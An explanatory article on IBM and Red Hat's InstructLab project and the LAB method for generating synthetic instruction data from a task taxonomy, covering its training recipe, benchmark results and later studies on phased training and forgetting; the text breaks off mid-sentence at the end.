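# InstructLab and the LAB method: IBM and Red Hat's attempt to let communities improve language models

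## What is InstructLab, and what problem was it meant to solve?

InstructLab is an open-source project for improving large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, best known for its version of the Linux operating system, launched it in May 2024. Anyone could submit a few example questions and answers on a subject that a model handled badly. The project would then use a second model to write many similar examples and train a shared model on the result. The name comes from LAB, short for Large-scale Alignment for chatBots, a training method that IBM researchers had published two months before the launch. The community effort lasted about sixteen months, until InstructLab announced in September 2025 that its components would continue as independent projects.

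InstructLab's founders saw two problems with how people improved language models. Good training examples cost too much, and nobody could combine the improvements that different people made to the same open model.

### From base model to chatbot

A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This stage, called pre-training, accounts for most of the cost. Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*, say it takes trillions of tokens and months of work by thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and fact but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

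Instruction tuning deals with that. The developer collects pairs of instructions and good responses. For example, an instruction might contain a news article and a request to summarise it in two lines, and the response would be a decent two-line summary. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the good responses more probable. It does this by raising the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs, where *x* is the instruction and *y* is the response.

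Preference tuning usually follows. People mark which of the model's responses they prefer, and the developer uses those judgements to train the model to produce more responses of that kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate scoring model on the judgements, then uses its scores to guide further training. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the judgements, without a scoring model.

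Sudalairaj and colleagues call these two later stages "alignment tuning", and the "alignment" in LAB's name has the same sense: training a model to follow instructions and do the tasks people want. Red Hat's *What is InstructLab*, an early explainer, describes the purpose of alignment tuning as making answers "as accurate and useful as possible". AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" for a more demanding goal, which is that a system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value, even when an instruction asks for something harmful or nobody is checking. Training a model to write convincing phishing emails on request would improve its alignment in LAB's sense but worsen it in the safety researchers' sense.

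The meanings of "alignment" also overlap, since developers often use preference tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Red Hat did not use the term consistently. In a launch-day article for developers, it defined alignment as making a model's answers accurate, unbiased and consistent with the values and goals of its users and creators, which is much closer to the safety researchers' meaning. LAB is a method for instruction tuning, and whether it also makes a model safer is a separate question.

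### Expensive examples and borrowed ones

Alignment tuning needs far less data than pre-training. To tune Llama 2, the open model family it released in 2023, Meta used tens of thousands of human-written instruction pairs and about a million human comparisons between responses. The usual explanation is that pre-training has already given the model most of the relevant abilities, and a modest amount of supervised training brings them out.

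But people have to write those pairs. Sudalairaj and colleagues describe the work as slow and costly because a developer has to screen annotators in several rounds until they agree with one another well enough, then coordinate large groups of them to get even a modest amount of data. A developer who later wants the model to handle another kind of task must commission more. Outsiders couldn't simply reuse what the large companies had paid for, because model builders, including those who called their models open, tended to keep their instruction data to themselves. One cheaper route was to use templates to turn existing datasets into instructions, but the resulting responses were often short and unnatural.

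By 2023 many developers had turned to synthetic data, or training examples written by a model. In Self-Instruct, a method from Yizhong Wang and colleagues, a model generates many new instructions from a small set written by humans. Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford then had a larger "teacher" model write the data and trained a smaller "student" model on it. Others had the teacher write progressively harder instructions or explain its reasoning in each answer.

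In all these methods, the teacher can pass on only what it can already do, so developers wanted the strongest teacher available, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Using it was cheap and it worked, but the terms of use of proprietary models typically forbid customers to use them to improve other models. Companies that wanted to sell the student model had to take those terms seriously, and IBM and Red Hat were planning to sell supported models with legal indemnity for the buyer.

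The LAB researchers instead used an open teacher model, Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI had released under a permissive licence. They conceded that it was weaker than GPT-4. GLAN, a rival method that appeared at about the same time, also organised its synthetic data around a human-curated tree of subjects, but it relied on GPT-4.

### Improvements that nobody could merge

The second complaint was about collaboration. In open-source software, a programmer who fixes a bug sends the change to the project as a "pull request". The maintainers read it and, if they like it, merge it into the main version alongside everyone else's fixes. Open models did not work this way. Someone who wanted Llama to know more about tax law could download the weights, train the model further and publish it, but the result was a fork, a separate copy with its own changes. *Open Source Community Instruction-tuning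 of Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by IBM Research engineer BJ Hargrave, described many forks and no version with all or even many of the community's changes.

Armand Ruiz published *Introducing InstructLab* (2024) on IBM's community site the day after the launch. He counted more than 6,000 Llama 3 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, only 19 days after Meta had released the original. The original model gained nothing from any of them, though Ruiz did not say how many were improvements that anyone would have wanted to merge, and many probably were not.

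Changes to a model's weights are harder to combine and review than changes to a program's code. When two programmers edit different lines of a program, both edits can usually be kept, and a maintainer can read each one before accepting it. Further training changes numbers throughout a model. No particular set of them holds the model's knowledge of tax law, for example, and a maintainer can't tell from the changed numbers whether the change is any good. Techniques for averaging the weights of related models existed, but they did not solve the problem of review.

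InstructLab's solution was to merge contributions as training data rather than as model weights. Contributors would send text, which people can read, discuss and combine, and the project would retrain the model on the combined collection. To teach a skill, a contributor needed two small files, one with questions and answers in YAML, a simple format for structured text, and one that named the sources. The instructions for contributors included a complete example, meant to teach a model to rhyme, that contained little more than five questions of the form "What are 5 words that rhyme with horn?" and their answers. RedMonk's *InstructLab* (2024), an analyst firm's commentary from the week after the launch, called such a submission the model equivalent of a pull request.

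InstructLab also differs from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many companies already used to give chatbots specialist knowledge. In RAG, software looks up relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the user's question, but the model stays the same. InstructLab changes the model's weights, so it can add skills as well as facts. RedMonk and Red Hat both presented the two as complementary, and a company could run RAG on top of a model it had tuned with InstructLab.

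### How the project began

LAB came out of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint research centre, where Akash Srivastava led the team. In an interview for Red Hat Research Quarterly's *AI DIY*, Srivastava recalled attending a workshop on multilingual models at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in New Orleans. The workshop was unrelated to the team's work, but a slide or poster showed a taxonomy, a branching tree of categories, and Srivastava thought such a tree could guide the generation of synthetic data. Whoever drew up the tree would decide what went into the model. The team had a prototype within three days, before the conference ended. Srivastava, who is fond of Labradors, first called the project "Labrador".

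The paper, by researchers at the MIT-IBM lab and IBM Research, followed in March 2024. It described the taxonomy, the procedure for generating data and a training schedule meant to add new abilities without wiping out old ones. It also reported benchmark results for two models, Labradorite and Merlinite. Inside IBM, researchers also used the technique on a code model from Granite, IBM's own family of language models, to make it better at modernising old mainframe software. According to *IBM and Red Hat Introduce InstructLab for Collaborative LLM Customization* (Pinkston, 2024), the speed of that work led IBM to bring in Red Hat.

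IBM and Red Hat announced the InstructLab community project on 7 May 2024 at Red Hat Summit, Red Hat's annual conference, in Denver. At the same time, IBM released a set of Granite language and code models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. InstructLab contributors could help improve the 7-billion-parameter English model. The two companies also announced a commercial product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI (RHEL AI), which bundled the Granite models and a supported version of the InstructLab tools with Red Hat's operating system so that businesses could tune models on their private data.

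InstructLab was a change of course for Red Hat, whose chief executive, Matt Hicks, had said at the previous year's summit that the company did not plan to get into AI models. According to TechTarget's *IBM throws its Red Hat into open source AI ring* (2024), Chris Wright, the chief technology officer, told reporters in Denver that the industry had been rallying around proprietary models at the time of Hicks's statement but had since become more open.

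### The claims at launch

In its press release, Red Hat (2024) said the project aimed to make contributing to a language model "as simple as contributing to any other open source project". Ruiz went further and predicted that InstructLab would change the game entirely, because a model's creators could regularly add new skills without retraining it in full.

Red Hat also said that contributors would not need to be data scientists. Hicks told the summit audience that open source had always depended on a broad pool of contributors, but that the barriers to fine-tuning a model such as Llama had been too high for anyone without a background in data science. Computer Weekly's report on the keynote, *Red Hat eyes AI workloads in platform moves*, described InstructLab as Red Hat's way of lowering those barriers. In an article for developers, Red Hat asked for "minimal technical experience" and particularly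 invited experts from non-technical fields, on subjects from Beyoncé to professional law. Contributors could run the tools on a laptop, though Red Hat noted in its explainer that this would only be a low-fidelity approximation of the full process.

Hicks also said in the keynote that it was now possible to teach a model a new skill "with five examples that before might have taken 5,000". A person writes those five examples, but the model still trains on far more, because the teacher model generates the rest. Five was also the minimum number of question-and-answer pairs that the project asked for in a new submission.

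InstructLab was also meant to incorporate contributions quickly. In an early version of the taxonomy guide, its maintainers wrote that they intended to retrain the shared model "as often as possible (at least weekly)", and told contributors to expect their changes in a model within days. Elsewhere in the guide they promised retraining only "on a regular basis", and Red Hat's own material used the same looser wording. The maintainers also limited what people could contribute at first. Anyone could submit skills, but the project would take only 50 contributions of factual knowledge, all from Wikipedia, and would-be contributors had to register and wait for acceptance.

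Training the InstructLab models every week needs a large computer, and Pinkston reported in June 2024 that IBM had dedicated Vela, its AI supercomputer, to these weekly updates. Pinkston's article summarises a post on IBM's research blog, most likely Kim Martineau's piece on the technology behind InstructLab, published the day before. Vela is part of IBM's cloud service, and *IBM Vela and Blue Vela AI Infrastructure* (2024) describes it as a system that many users share for training large models and for other AI work. RCR Wireless' *IBM and Red Hat eye ‘community-driven’ gen AI for Industry 4.0*, a trade-press report on another IBM post, also said the updates would be weekly, but that Red Hat would carry them out.

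RedMonk, which counts IBM and Red Hat among its customers, considered what would happen if InstructLab succeeded. A large number of contributions could improve models quickly, but would also bring in text of every kind from unvetted contributors. The industry had spent decades working out licences and procedures for source code, but had no settled ones for this kind of contribution. RedMonk thought developers would probably welcome the lower barriers, but was less sure that their employers would.

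## How does LAB turn a few examples into a trained model?

LAB generates training data from a tree of tasks, then trains a base model on that data in a set order. Sudalairaj and colleagues applied it to two open base models, using Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as the teacher for both. Llama 2 13B became Labradorite-13B, and Mistral-7B became Merlinite-7B.

### The tree of tasks

The taxonomy has three main branches: knowledge, foundational skills and compositional skills. Each branch divides into narrower categories, ending in leaf nodes that each represent a single task or subject. In the original method, a new leaf needed one to three hand-written examples, while the InstructLab project later asked for five. A developer can look through the tree for tasks the model lacks and add a leaf for each.

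The knowledge branch divides first by type of document, such as textbooks or technical manuals, and then by domain, such as finance or statistics. Its leaves hold source documents as well as sample questions and answers. Keeping the documents in the tree lets the developer see where each text came from and leave out any without a suitable licence.

Foundational skills are mathematics, coding, linguistic ability and reasoning. Sudalairaj and colleagues took the data for these from existing public datasets. Compositional skills are tasks that need both knowledge and foundational skills. The researchers' example is writing a company-wide email about last quarter's performance and guidance for the coming year. A model has to understand revenue, profit and loss, do basic arithmetic and know how to write a formal email.

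### Why each prompt uses seeds from one leaf

LAB's main idea concerns which of the hand-written examples, or seeds, go into each prompt to the teacher.

The usual approach came from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which started with a single pool of 175 human-written tasks. Each prompt showed the model eight tasks drawn at random from the pool, six written by humans and two the model had generated earlier, and the model continued the list with new ones. A new instruction joined the pool only if its wording differed enough from those already there. The process produced about 52,000 instructions.

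With six human-written tasks per prompt, each of the 175 appears in about 3% of prompts, always beside seven others. Sudalairaj and colleagues argue that such a prompt amounts to an average of the whole pool. Because it doesn't point to any one task, the teacher mostly produces questions from its "dominant modes", the kinds it is most likely to generate, and rarely covers unusual tasks. LAB instead goes through the tree leaf by leaf and builds each prompt only from that leaf's seeds. A prompt about quarterly emails contains only examples of quarterly emails, and an obscure task gets its own prompts just as a common one does.

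The argument is plausible, but the researchers illustrated it with sketched curves and did not generate data both ways to compare the results. It is also stronger on coverage of tasks than on variety within a task. The tree ensures that the teacher writes examples for every leaf, but the teacher could still write fifty versions of much the same email. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) observed in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* that models shown a few examples tend to write new instructions similar to them. If so, a leaf with one seed may be more prone to repetition than a varied pool of seeds. Wang and colleagues, though, found a decent number of instructions in their data that had little overlap with their seeds.

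Li and colleagues' own method, GLAN, uses no seed examples. GPT-4 drafted a tree of human knowledge, which people pruned to 126 disciplines. GPT-4 then listed the subjects in each discipline, wrote a syllabus for every subject and wrote homework questions on concepts sampled from the syllabus. GPT-3.5, which is cheaper and faster, answered them, producing 10 million question-and-answer pairs. GLAN needs less human work than LAB and covers more subjects, but all its data comes from what the OpenAI models already contain. A company could add its expense policy as a discipline, but GPT-4 would have to write the syllabus without seeing the policy.

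### Writing and grading examples of a skill

To generate data for a skill, LAB runs Mixtral through four stages, each with its own prompt. The company email is an example of this process, with illustrative figures and sample requests.

Suppose the email leaf has one seed. Its instruction gives a software firm's revenue and costs for two quarters and asks for an email to all staff, and its response is a good email. In the first stage, Mixtral receives the seed's instruction without the response and must write a set number of new instructions. Under the prompt, these must be diverse, clear, safe and unlike a template. They must also keep strictly to the example's style and format, which somewhat conflicts with the requirement for diversity. Mixtral might produce one request about a retailer whose revenue fell from $50 million to $45 million, and another that asks for an email on a real airline's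 latest results but supplies no figures.

In the second stage, Mixtral removes questions that are irrelevant to the task, potentially harmful or beyond what a language model can answer. It should remove the airline request, because the model has no access to the results.

Mixtral then answers the remaining questions. It uses one prompt for precise answers, as in science, mathematics and data extraction, and another for creative answers, as in writing and role-play. The email doesn't clearly belong to either category because it is a piece of writing that needs correct numbers.

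In the last stage, Mixtral grades each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 3, briefly explaining its judgement before giving the score. A 1 means the answer is wrong, irrelevant, incomplete or unsafe. A 2 means it is correct but brief, without explanation. A 3 is for a detailed, well-written answer that shows expert knowledge. An email to the retailer's staff that put the fall in revenue at 11% would deserve a 1, because $5 million out of $50 million is 10%. (The 11% comes from dividing by the new figure instead of the old one.) A correct two-sentence email would get a 2.

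Sudalairaj and colleagues say that this stage removes pairs that are incorrect, irrelevant or contrary to the rules in the prompts. They do not report what share of pairs they removed or the minimum score for keeping one, so it is unclear whether they kept the answers that scored 2. If they dropped them, the student model would have learned almost entirely from long answers, even to questions that needed only a short one.

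### What a self-grading teacher can miss

Mixtral writes the question and the answer, then grades the answer. It can probably catch many obvious faults, such as an answer that is cut off or goes off topic. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one, particularly when the grader has to give its reasons first. But if Mixtral learned something false in training, the same error can lead it both to write a wrong answer and to accept that answer when grading. For example, it might divide by $45 million when it writes the email and again when it checks the percentage.

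Generated training data can contain many errors. Wang and colleagues had one of their own team label 200 randomly chosen samples from the Self-Instruct data. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the sample was valid in 54%. They argued that the data was still useful for training, since most of the faulty samples had the right format or were partly correct. LAB's data was very likely better, because Self-Instruct used the original GPT-3, without instruction tuning, as its generator and filtered the results with simple rules. Sudalairaj and colleagues did not report a human check of LAB's data, so it is hard to say how much better it was.

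### Writing questions from a document

For knowledge, the teacher's own gaps are a more serious problem. Many subjects, such as a company's internal procedures, are missing from every model's training data, and a teacher that wasn't trained on the material will tend to make it up. LAB therefore gives Mixtral a source document along with the leaf's seed questions and answers. Mixtral writes new questions and answers based on the document, then checks that each answer is faithful to the text.

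Long documents have to be processed in pieces. In a demonstration version of the method, IBM splits a biology text into 800-token chunks and has the model write questions about each one. It then checks the answers for relevance and faithfulness.

When LAB generates skills data, the first stage relies on knowledge stored in Mixtral, the teacher model, to produce varied questions. For the company email, Mixtral must supply the business vocabulary and the arithmetic. Red Hat wrote in a general account of InstructLab that the process "isn't using knowledge stored by the teacher model", which describes the aim of knowledge generation but not how LAB generates skills data.

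This check should be more dependable than the grading of skills because the grader can compare an answer with a source document from outside the model. It still can't detect a mistake in the document. If a finance textbook gives an outdated tax rate, an answer that repeats the rate counts as faithful. The check also applies only to generated answers, so nothing in the process will flag an important passage if Mixtral never writes a question about it.

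### The order of training

Training on the finished data has two phases. In the first, the model trains on knowledge in the form of short answers, then on long answers and foundational skills. In the second, it trains on compositional skills. From the second step of the first phase onwards, the developer mixes in data from earlier steps, known as a replay buffer, so that the model keeps practising what it has already learned. The email examples come in the second phase, after the finance and arithmetic data, some of which is mixed in with them.

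| Stage | New data | Replayed data | Samples | Passes for Labradorite / Merlinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tuning, step 1 | Knowledge with short answers | None | 630,000 | 5 / 4 |
| Knowledge tuning, step 2 | Knowledge with long answers; foundational skills | Step 1 | 230,000 | 7 / 4 |
| Skills tuning | Compositional skills | Steps 1 and 2 | 550,000 | 7 / 7 |

Sudalairaj and colleagues do not say how much old data they replayed. They report that starting with knowledge and foundational skills gave significantly better benchmark results, a finding some of them later revisited. At the end of each phase, they chose the best saved version of the model. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, for knowledge and MT-Bench, a scored test of conversation, for skills. They preferred fairly early versions, which they found more reliable, even when a later one might have scored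 higher.

The batch size was 3,840, which means that the model processed 3,840 samples before each update to its weights. Few computers can hold that many at once, so the software works through smaller groups and adds up their effects before it makes the update. The researchers chose such a large batch to keep training stable across very different tasks. One pass through the 630,000 samples of the first step took

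630,000 ÷ 3,840 ≈ 164 updates.

Labradorite's five passes therefore came to about 820 updates, and Merlinite's four to about 656.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. It was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the Llama-based model and 1 × 10⁻⁶, twenty times smaller, for the Mistral-based one. Both started with a warm-up, in which the rate rises in a straight line to its target. At update *t* of a warm-up lasting *W* updates, the rate is

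η × min(1, *t*/*W*),

where η is the target rate. The researchers list a warm-up of 385 updates for Labradorite, which would have ended during the third pass. For Merlinite they list 800, more than the 656 updates in the whole first step. If that figure applied to the first step, the rate would have reached only 82% of its target before the step was over.

Sudalairaj and colleagues hypothesized that a long warm-up helps a model move from broad patterns in the data to particular tasks. But in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found that leaving out the warm-up did no harm, and that a constant learning rate worked as well as one that declines over time. The second finding fits LAB's practice. The original team had avoided letting the rate fall towards zero during the intermediate phases because doing so made the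 next phase unstable.

The sample counts in the LAB paper do not quite agree. Sudalairaj and colleagues report about 1.2 million synthetic samples, 617,000 for knowledge and 588,000 for skills, but the three training stages add up to 1.41 million. The public datasets for foundational skills, which were not synthetic, may account for some of the difference. These datasets can't account for all of it if the first stage contained only knowledge, as the researchers' list of phases indicates, because that stage's 630,000 samples already exceed the total for knowledge. Elsewhere, however, the researchers say they divided the foundational skills between both knowledge stages according to the length of the answers.

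### How the software changed the recipe

Mixtral is too large for most laptops, so not all of InstructLab's first users could run it. Around the time of the launch, InstructLab's command-line tool used a compressed copy of Merlinite-7B as the default teacher. Users who followed the standard instructions also trained Merlinite, so the student learned from examples written by a copy of itself. In a sample run in those instructions, generating about 100 examples took 100 minutes. Users with better hardware could switch to Mixtral. In the commercial product RHEL AI, Mixtral graded the generated questions and answers, according to Red Hat's *Running SDG on RHEL AI v1.1 with the --model flag*.

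Knowledge generation changed more. *What is InstructLab and why do developers need it?*, Begum's article for IBM's developer site, describes a later version that summarises each document before writing questions. The teacher writes a detailed summary, copies key passages word for word and lists separate facts, then writes questions and answers from all three. This gives the student several versions of the same information. Red Hat's *Generate synthetic data*, a guide to the successor software, explains that this helps because a given fact usually appears only once or twice in a model's pre-training data, which leaves its knowledge of specialist subjects patchy.

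The faithfulness check also became more detailed. In Begum's account, the teacher identifies every claim in an answer and compares each one with the source document. This makes the grader more likely to catch a single invented detail in a long answer than if it judged the answer as a whole. RHPDS's *Appendix*, part of a Red Hat training course, describes a similar change from a generator that went through the material once to one that uses repeated rounds of planning, criticism and judgement. The *Appendix* recommends up to 100,000 questions and answers on a company's own subject, combined with 300,000 skills samples so that the model keeps its existing abilities.

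By October 2025 data generation had moved to a separate project called SDG Hub, for "synthetic data generation". Red Hat (2025) introduced it in an article co-written by two of LAB's creators, Shivchander Sudalairaj and Abhishek Bhandwaldar. SDG Hub replaces the fixed procedure with blocks that developers can connect as they like, such as one that sends a prompt to a model and another that extracts the answer from the reply. Developers can also use any model as the teacher. One of the article's code samples calls OpenAI's GPT-4o, although LAB was designed to avoid the need for proprietary models like it.

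SDG Hub's standard procedure for knowledge still begins with summaries and checks the answers. Red Hat recommends at least ten summaries per document, with three questions and answers for each, and reports that a student memorises more as the total length of the summaries grows. More summaries also take more computing time. Red Hat estimated that a run with 50 summaries for each of 266 articles would take about 15 hours with gpt-oss-120b, a much newer open model, as the teacher on four Nvidia H100 chips. A run with a single list of key facts per article took about 21 minutes.

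## Does LAB work, and does it make a model safer?

LAB worked by the standards of early 2024. Using a weaker, open teacher, it produced two chatbots that could compete with models trained on data from GPT-4. It is much less clear which parts of the method were responsible, and there is little evidence that LAB makes a model safer.

Sudalairaj and colleagues compared each of their models with others built on the same base model. This is sensible, since most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training. They compared Labradorite with Orca-2, WizardLM-13B and Meta's chat version of Llama 2, and Merlinite with Zephyr-7B and Mistral AI's instruction-tuned model. WizardLM and Zephyr each had the highest MT-Bench score on a public leaderboard among models built on its base model.

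Besides MMLU and MT-Bench, the researchers used four tests: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school maths problems). MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the rest are percentages.

| Model | Source of tuning data | MT-Bench | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
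|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Built on Llama 2 13B* | | | | | | | |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Human annotators | 6.65 | 54.58 | 59.81 | 82.52 | 75.93 | 34.80 |
| Orca-2 | GPT-4 | 6.15 | 60.37 | 59.73 | 79.86 | 78.22 | 48.22 |
| WizardLM-13B | GPT-4 | 7.20 | 54.83 | 60.24 | 82.62 | 76.40 | 43.75 |
| Labradorite-13B | Mixtral (LAB) | 7.23 | 58.89 | 61.69 | 83.15 | 79.56 | 40.11 |
| *Built on Mistral-7B* | | | | | | | |
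| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Public datasets | 6.84 | 60.37 | 63.65 | 84.76 | 76.80 | 41.85 |
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 61.07 | 63.74 | 84.19 | 78.06 | 34.04 |
| Merlinite-7B | Mixtral (LAB) | 7.66 | 64.88 | 63.99 | 84.37 | 78.24 | 44.58 |

Sudalairaj and colleagues described both models as state of the art on MT-Bench among models built on the same base models. Labradorite's claim rests on a lead of 0.03 points over WizardLM, which is too small to mean much. Labradorite also trailed Orca-2 on MMLU and did worse than both Orca-2 and WizardLM at maths, perhaps because GPT-4 was a better teacher model for maths than Mixtral.

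Merlinite's results are more convincing. It beat Zephyr by 0.32 points on MT-Bench and by almost four percentage points on MMLU. It also led Zephyr by more than ten points on GSM8K, but Zephyr was unusually weak on that benchmark, and Merlinite's lead over Mistral AI's own model there was under three points.

### What the scores leave open

The researchers used MMLU and MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints (saved versions of their models) to keep, then reported scores on the same two tests. This tends to inflate the results, because when equally good checkpoints get different scores by chance, the highest-scoring one looks better than it is. MT-Bench scores are more affected because the researchers used that test in the last phase to pick the finished model. Their preference for fairly early checkpoints may have limited the inflation.

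The LAB researchers also averaged three runs for their own models' MT-Bench scores but took rival models' scores from the leaderboard. The judge model's scores vary somewhat between runs, so small gaps between the two sets are hard to interpret.

The other four tests are better evidence because the researchers do not list them among the tests they used to choose checkpoints. Labradorite came first among the Llama models on three of the four, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Merlinite beat Zephyr on all four, but by only about 0.2 points on each except GSM8K.

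A bigger gap is the lack of direct evidence that LAB prevents catastrophic forgetting, as it was supposed to. Showing that a model has kept its abilities requires testing it before and after training, but Sudalairaj and colleagues gave no scores for the untuned Llama 2 or Mistral models, or for their own models between phases. They argued that LAB preserved knowledge and reasoning because the finished models did well against their rivals, but a model can lose some of what it knew and still beat a rival that lost more.

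"LAB: Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots" includes no experiment that changed one part of the method and kept the rest, such as drawing seeds at random or leaving out replay. The good scores could therefore come from the taxonomy, the filtering, the unusually large batches or just the amount of synthetic data (1.2 million examples).

The researchers also didn't test their claim that LAB can give a student model knowledge its teacher lacks. MMLU covers standard academic and professional subjects, many of which were probably in the training data of Mixtral, the teacher. A proper test would train the student on documents that weren't in Mixtral's training data, then ask it questions about them. Red Hat later used a test closer to this for SDG Hub, the successor software, with 4,609 questions about 266 articles, but that test measures newer ways of generating data.

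### The team tests its own recipe

In December 2024 Pareja and colleagues, who included five of LAB's six authors, published the kind of controlled experiment the original paper lacked. They compared phased training with stacked training, in which the developer mixes all the data and trains on it in a single phase.

The data came from a LAB taxonomy and contained 825,487 samples: 308,343 simple instructions, 231,178 questions and answers from textbooks, and 285,966 examples of complex skills such as writing emails and poetry. For phased training, the researchers trained Granite 7B on these three sets in that order, starting each new phase from the best checkpoint of the previous one. For stacked training, they trained the model on the combined data with the same settings.

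| Benchmark | Untuned Granite 7B | Stacked | Phased | Samples to peak, stacked | Samples to peak, phased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 3.69 million | 7.86 million |
| MT-Bench | – | 6.77 | 6.76 | 4.39 million | 8.06 million |
| ARC | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 3.69 million | 8.06 million |
| GSM8K | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 3.69 million | 8.06 million |

The sample counts include repeats, so 3.69 million is about four and a half passes through the data. Stacked training did as well as phased training on every benchmark with about half the computation. Phased training takes more computation partly because the developer has to run each phase past its best point to find it.

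ARC scores fell slightly under both methods, from 0.78 to 0.76 and 0.74, which suggests that neither order of training fully prevented forgetting. The original paper lacks this kind of before-and-after comparison.

The researchers then tried splitting the data by length, with short answers before long ones, and again found no advantage in phases. With the same kind of split on Llama 3.2 3B, phased training did clearly worse than stacked training, scoring 0.53 against 0.57 on MMLU and 4.30 against 5.00 on MT-Bench. The untuned Llama model had scored 0.56 on MMLU, so phased training slightly lowered its score. However, stacked training needed more samples to reach its peak on four of the seven benchmarks for this model. Stacked training also did better in a test on Granite 3B, but the researchers had doubled the batch size for the stacked run, so the effect of stacking can't be separated from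 that of batch size.

A defender of LAB could argue that these experiments made little use of replay, and that a larger replay buffer might have helped phased training. Pareja and colleagues mention replay only for the split by length, where they mixed 1% of the short answers into the second phase. But the more old data a developer replays, the more the last phase resembles stacked training, because the model is again learning from everything at once. Good results with a large buffer would therefore be weak evidence for training in phases.

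After the new experiments, the team recommended stacked training instead of the phased training it had previously preferred. Red Hat's products and publicity took longer to change. In its instructions for RHEL AI 1.5, Red Hat still told users to use MT-Bench to score checkpoints from multi-phase training. The Red Hat AI Innovation Team's undated web page, *InstructLab Research*, lists the new paper but still describes InstructLab as a multi-phase method.

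Other parts of the recipe held up better. With stacked training on Granite 7B, raising the batch size from 128 to 3,840 lifted the MT-Bench score from 6.41 to 6.77. Doubling it to 7,680 added only 0.06 and took about twice as many samples. Low learning rates also helped. Granite's MT-Bench score fell steadily as the rate rose, from 6.76 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.47 at 1 × 10⁻⁴, while Mistral did best at 1 × 10⁻⁶. The best rate for each model was LAB's original setting, but it was also the lowest the researchers tried on that model, so a lower one might have been better. The long warm-up turned out to be unnecessary.

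The study also offers weak evidence that LAB's data was good. Pareja and colleagues trained Granite 7B on TULU as well, a well-known mixture of instructions from people and GPT-4. With the same large batch size, this version scored 0.50 on MMLU and 0.28 on GSM8K, compared with 0.53 and 0.39 for the version trained on LAB data. However, the researchers did not present this as a comparison of datasets, and they seem to have scored the two sets of models differently, since results on another benchmark differ by a factor of four.

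All these experiments used models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, so they don't cover models as large as the 13-billion-parameter Labradorite. The researchers ran each configuration with a single random seed and reported each benchmark's peak score, which repeats the original problem of choosing checkpoints by their test results. Under these conditions, a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. The evidence that phases bring no visible benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that stacked training is better.

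### Was forgetting solved?

Several of the same researchers later developed a different way to reduce forgetting, which suggests they did not think LAB had solved the problem. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) proposed a technique now known as orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) in *Sculpting Subspaces*. It limits which changes training can make to the model's weights, so it doesn't need a store of old data.

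A language model contains many weight matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list. Any such matrix *W* can be written as a sum,

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term detects one pattern *v* in the input and adds a corresponding pattern *u* to the output, with strength σ. Nayak and colleagues assume that the strongest terms hold most of what the model has learned, and they found that removing many of the weak ones did little harm. OSFT therefore freezes the strong terms and trains the weak ones.

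The share of terms that it freezes in each layer is

*r* = *m* + *I*(*t* − *m*),

where *I* measures the layer's importance, with an average of 1, and *m* and *t* are settings that the developer chooses. In the 2026 conference version of *Sculpting Subspaces*, the researchers recommend 0.1 for *m* and 0.8 for *t*. A layer of average importance then keeps 80% of its terms frozen, while one with half that importance keeps 45%.

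They tested OSFT by training Llama 2 7B Chat on eight tasks in a row, including coding, arithmetic and questions in several languages. After the last task, average accuracy across all eight was 48.4%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on all eight tasks together did better, at 52.3%. This fits the result on stacked training. A developer who still has the old data can do well by mixing it in, so OSFT is mainly useful to developers who don't have it.

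Nayak and colleagues also provided some of the evidence on replay that the LAB paper lacked. In a test with five tasks and a smaller model, T5-Large, ordinary fine-tuning ended with an average accuracy of 28.5%, replay with 57.8% and OSFT with 75.9%. Replay helped, but much forgetting remained. However, these were mostly short classification tasks, and LAB's replay buffer may have been larger.

In July 2026 Red Hat (2026) promoted OSFT with an example of forgetting in which a model that could solve 29% of a set of school maths problems solved only 2% after ordinary fine-tuning on eight new tasks. Red Hat did not mention that OSFT had a similar problem. In the first version of their paper, Nayak and colleagues reported that their own OSFT model's maths score fell from 26.1 to 7.7 after the eight tasks. Its scores rose on four of the other five general tests, most of all on questions in various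 languages. The researchers described the forgetting as "near-negligible", but that is hard to reconcile with the model losing most of its ability at maths.

A test by outside researchers was also unfavourable. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on science, finance, pathology and medicine, then measured its general abilities. OSFT and a related method preserved these better than ordinary fine-tuning, but scores still fell by 18 to 26 percentage points on average. With the researchers' own technique, they fell by about one point. The researchers had an interest in their technique doing better, but they ran OSFT with its official settings and gave a specific reason for its losses.

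The reason lies in how OSFT filters the gradient *G*, the change that training would otherwise make. It uses

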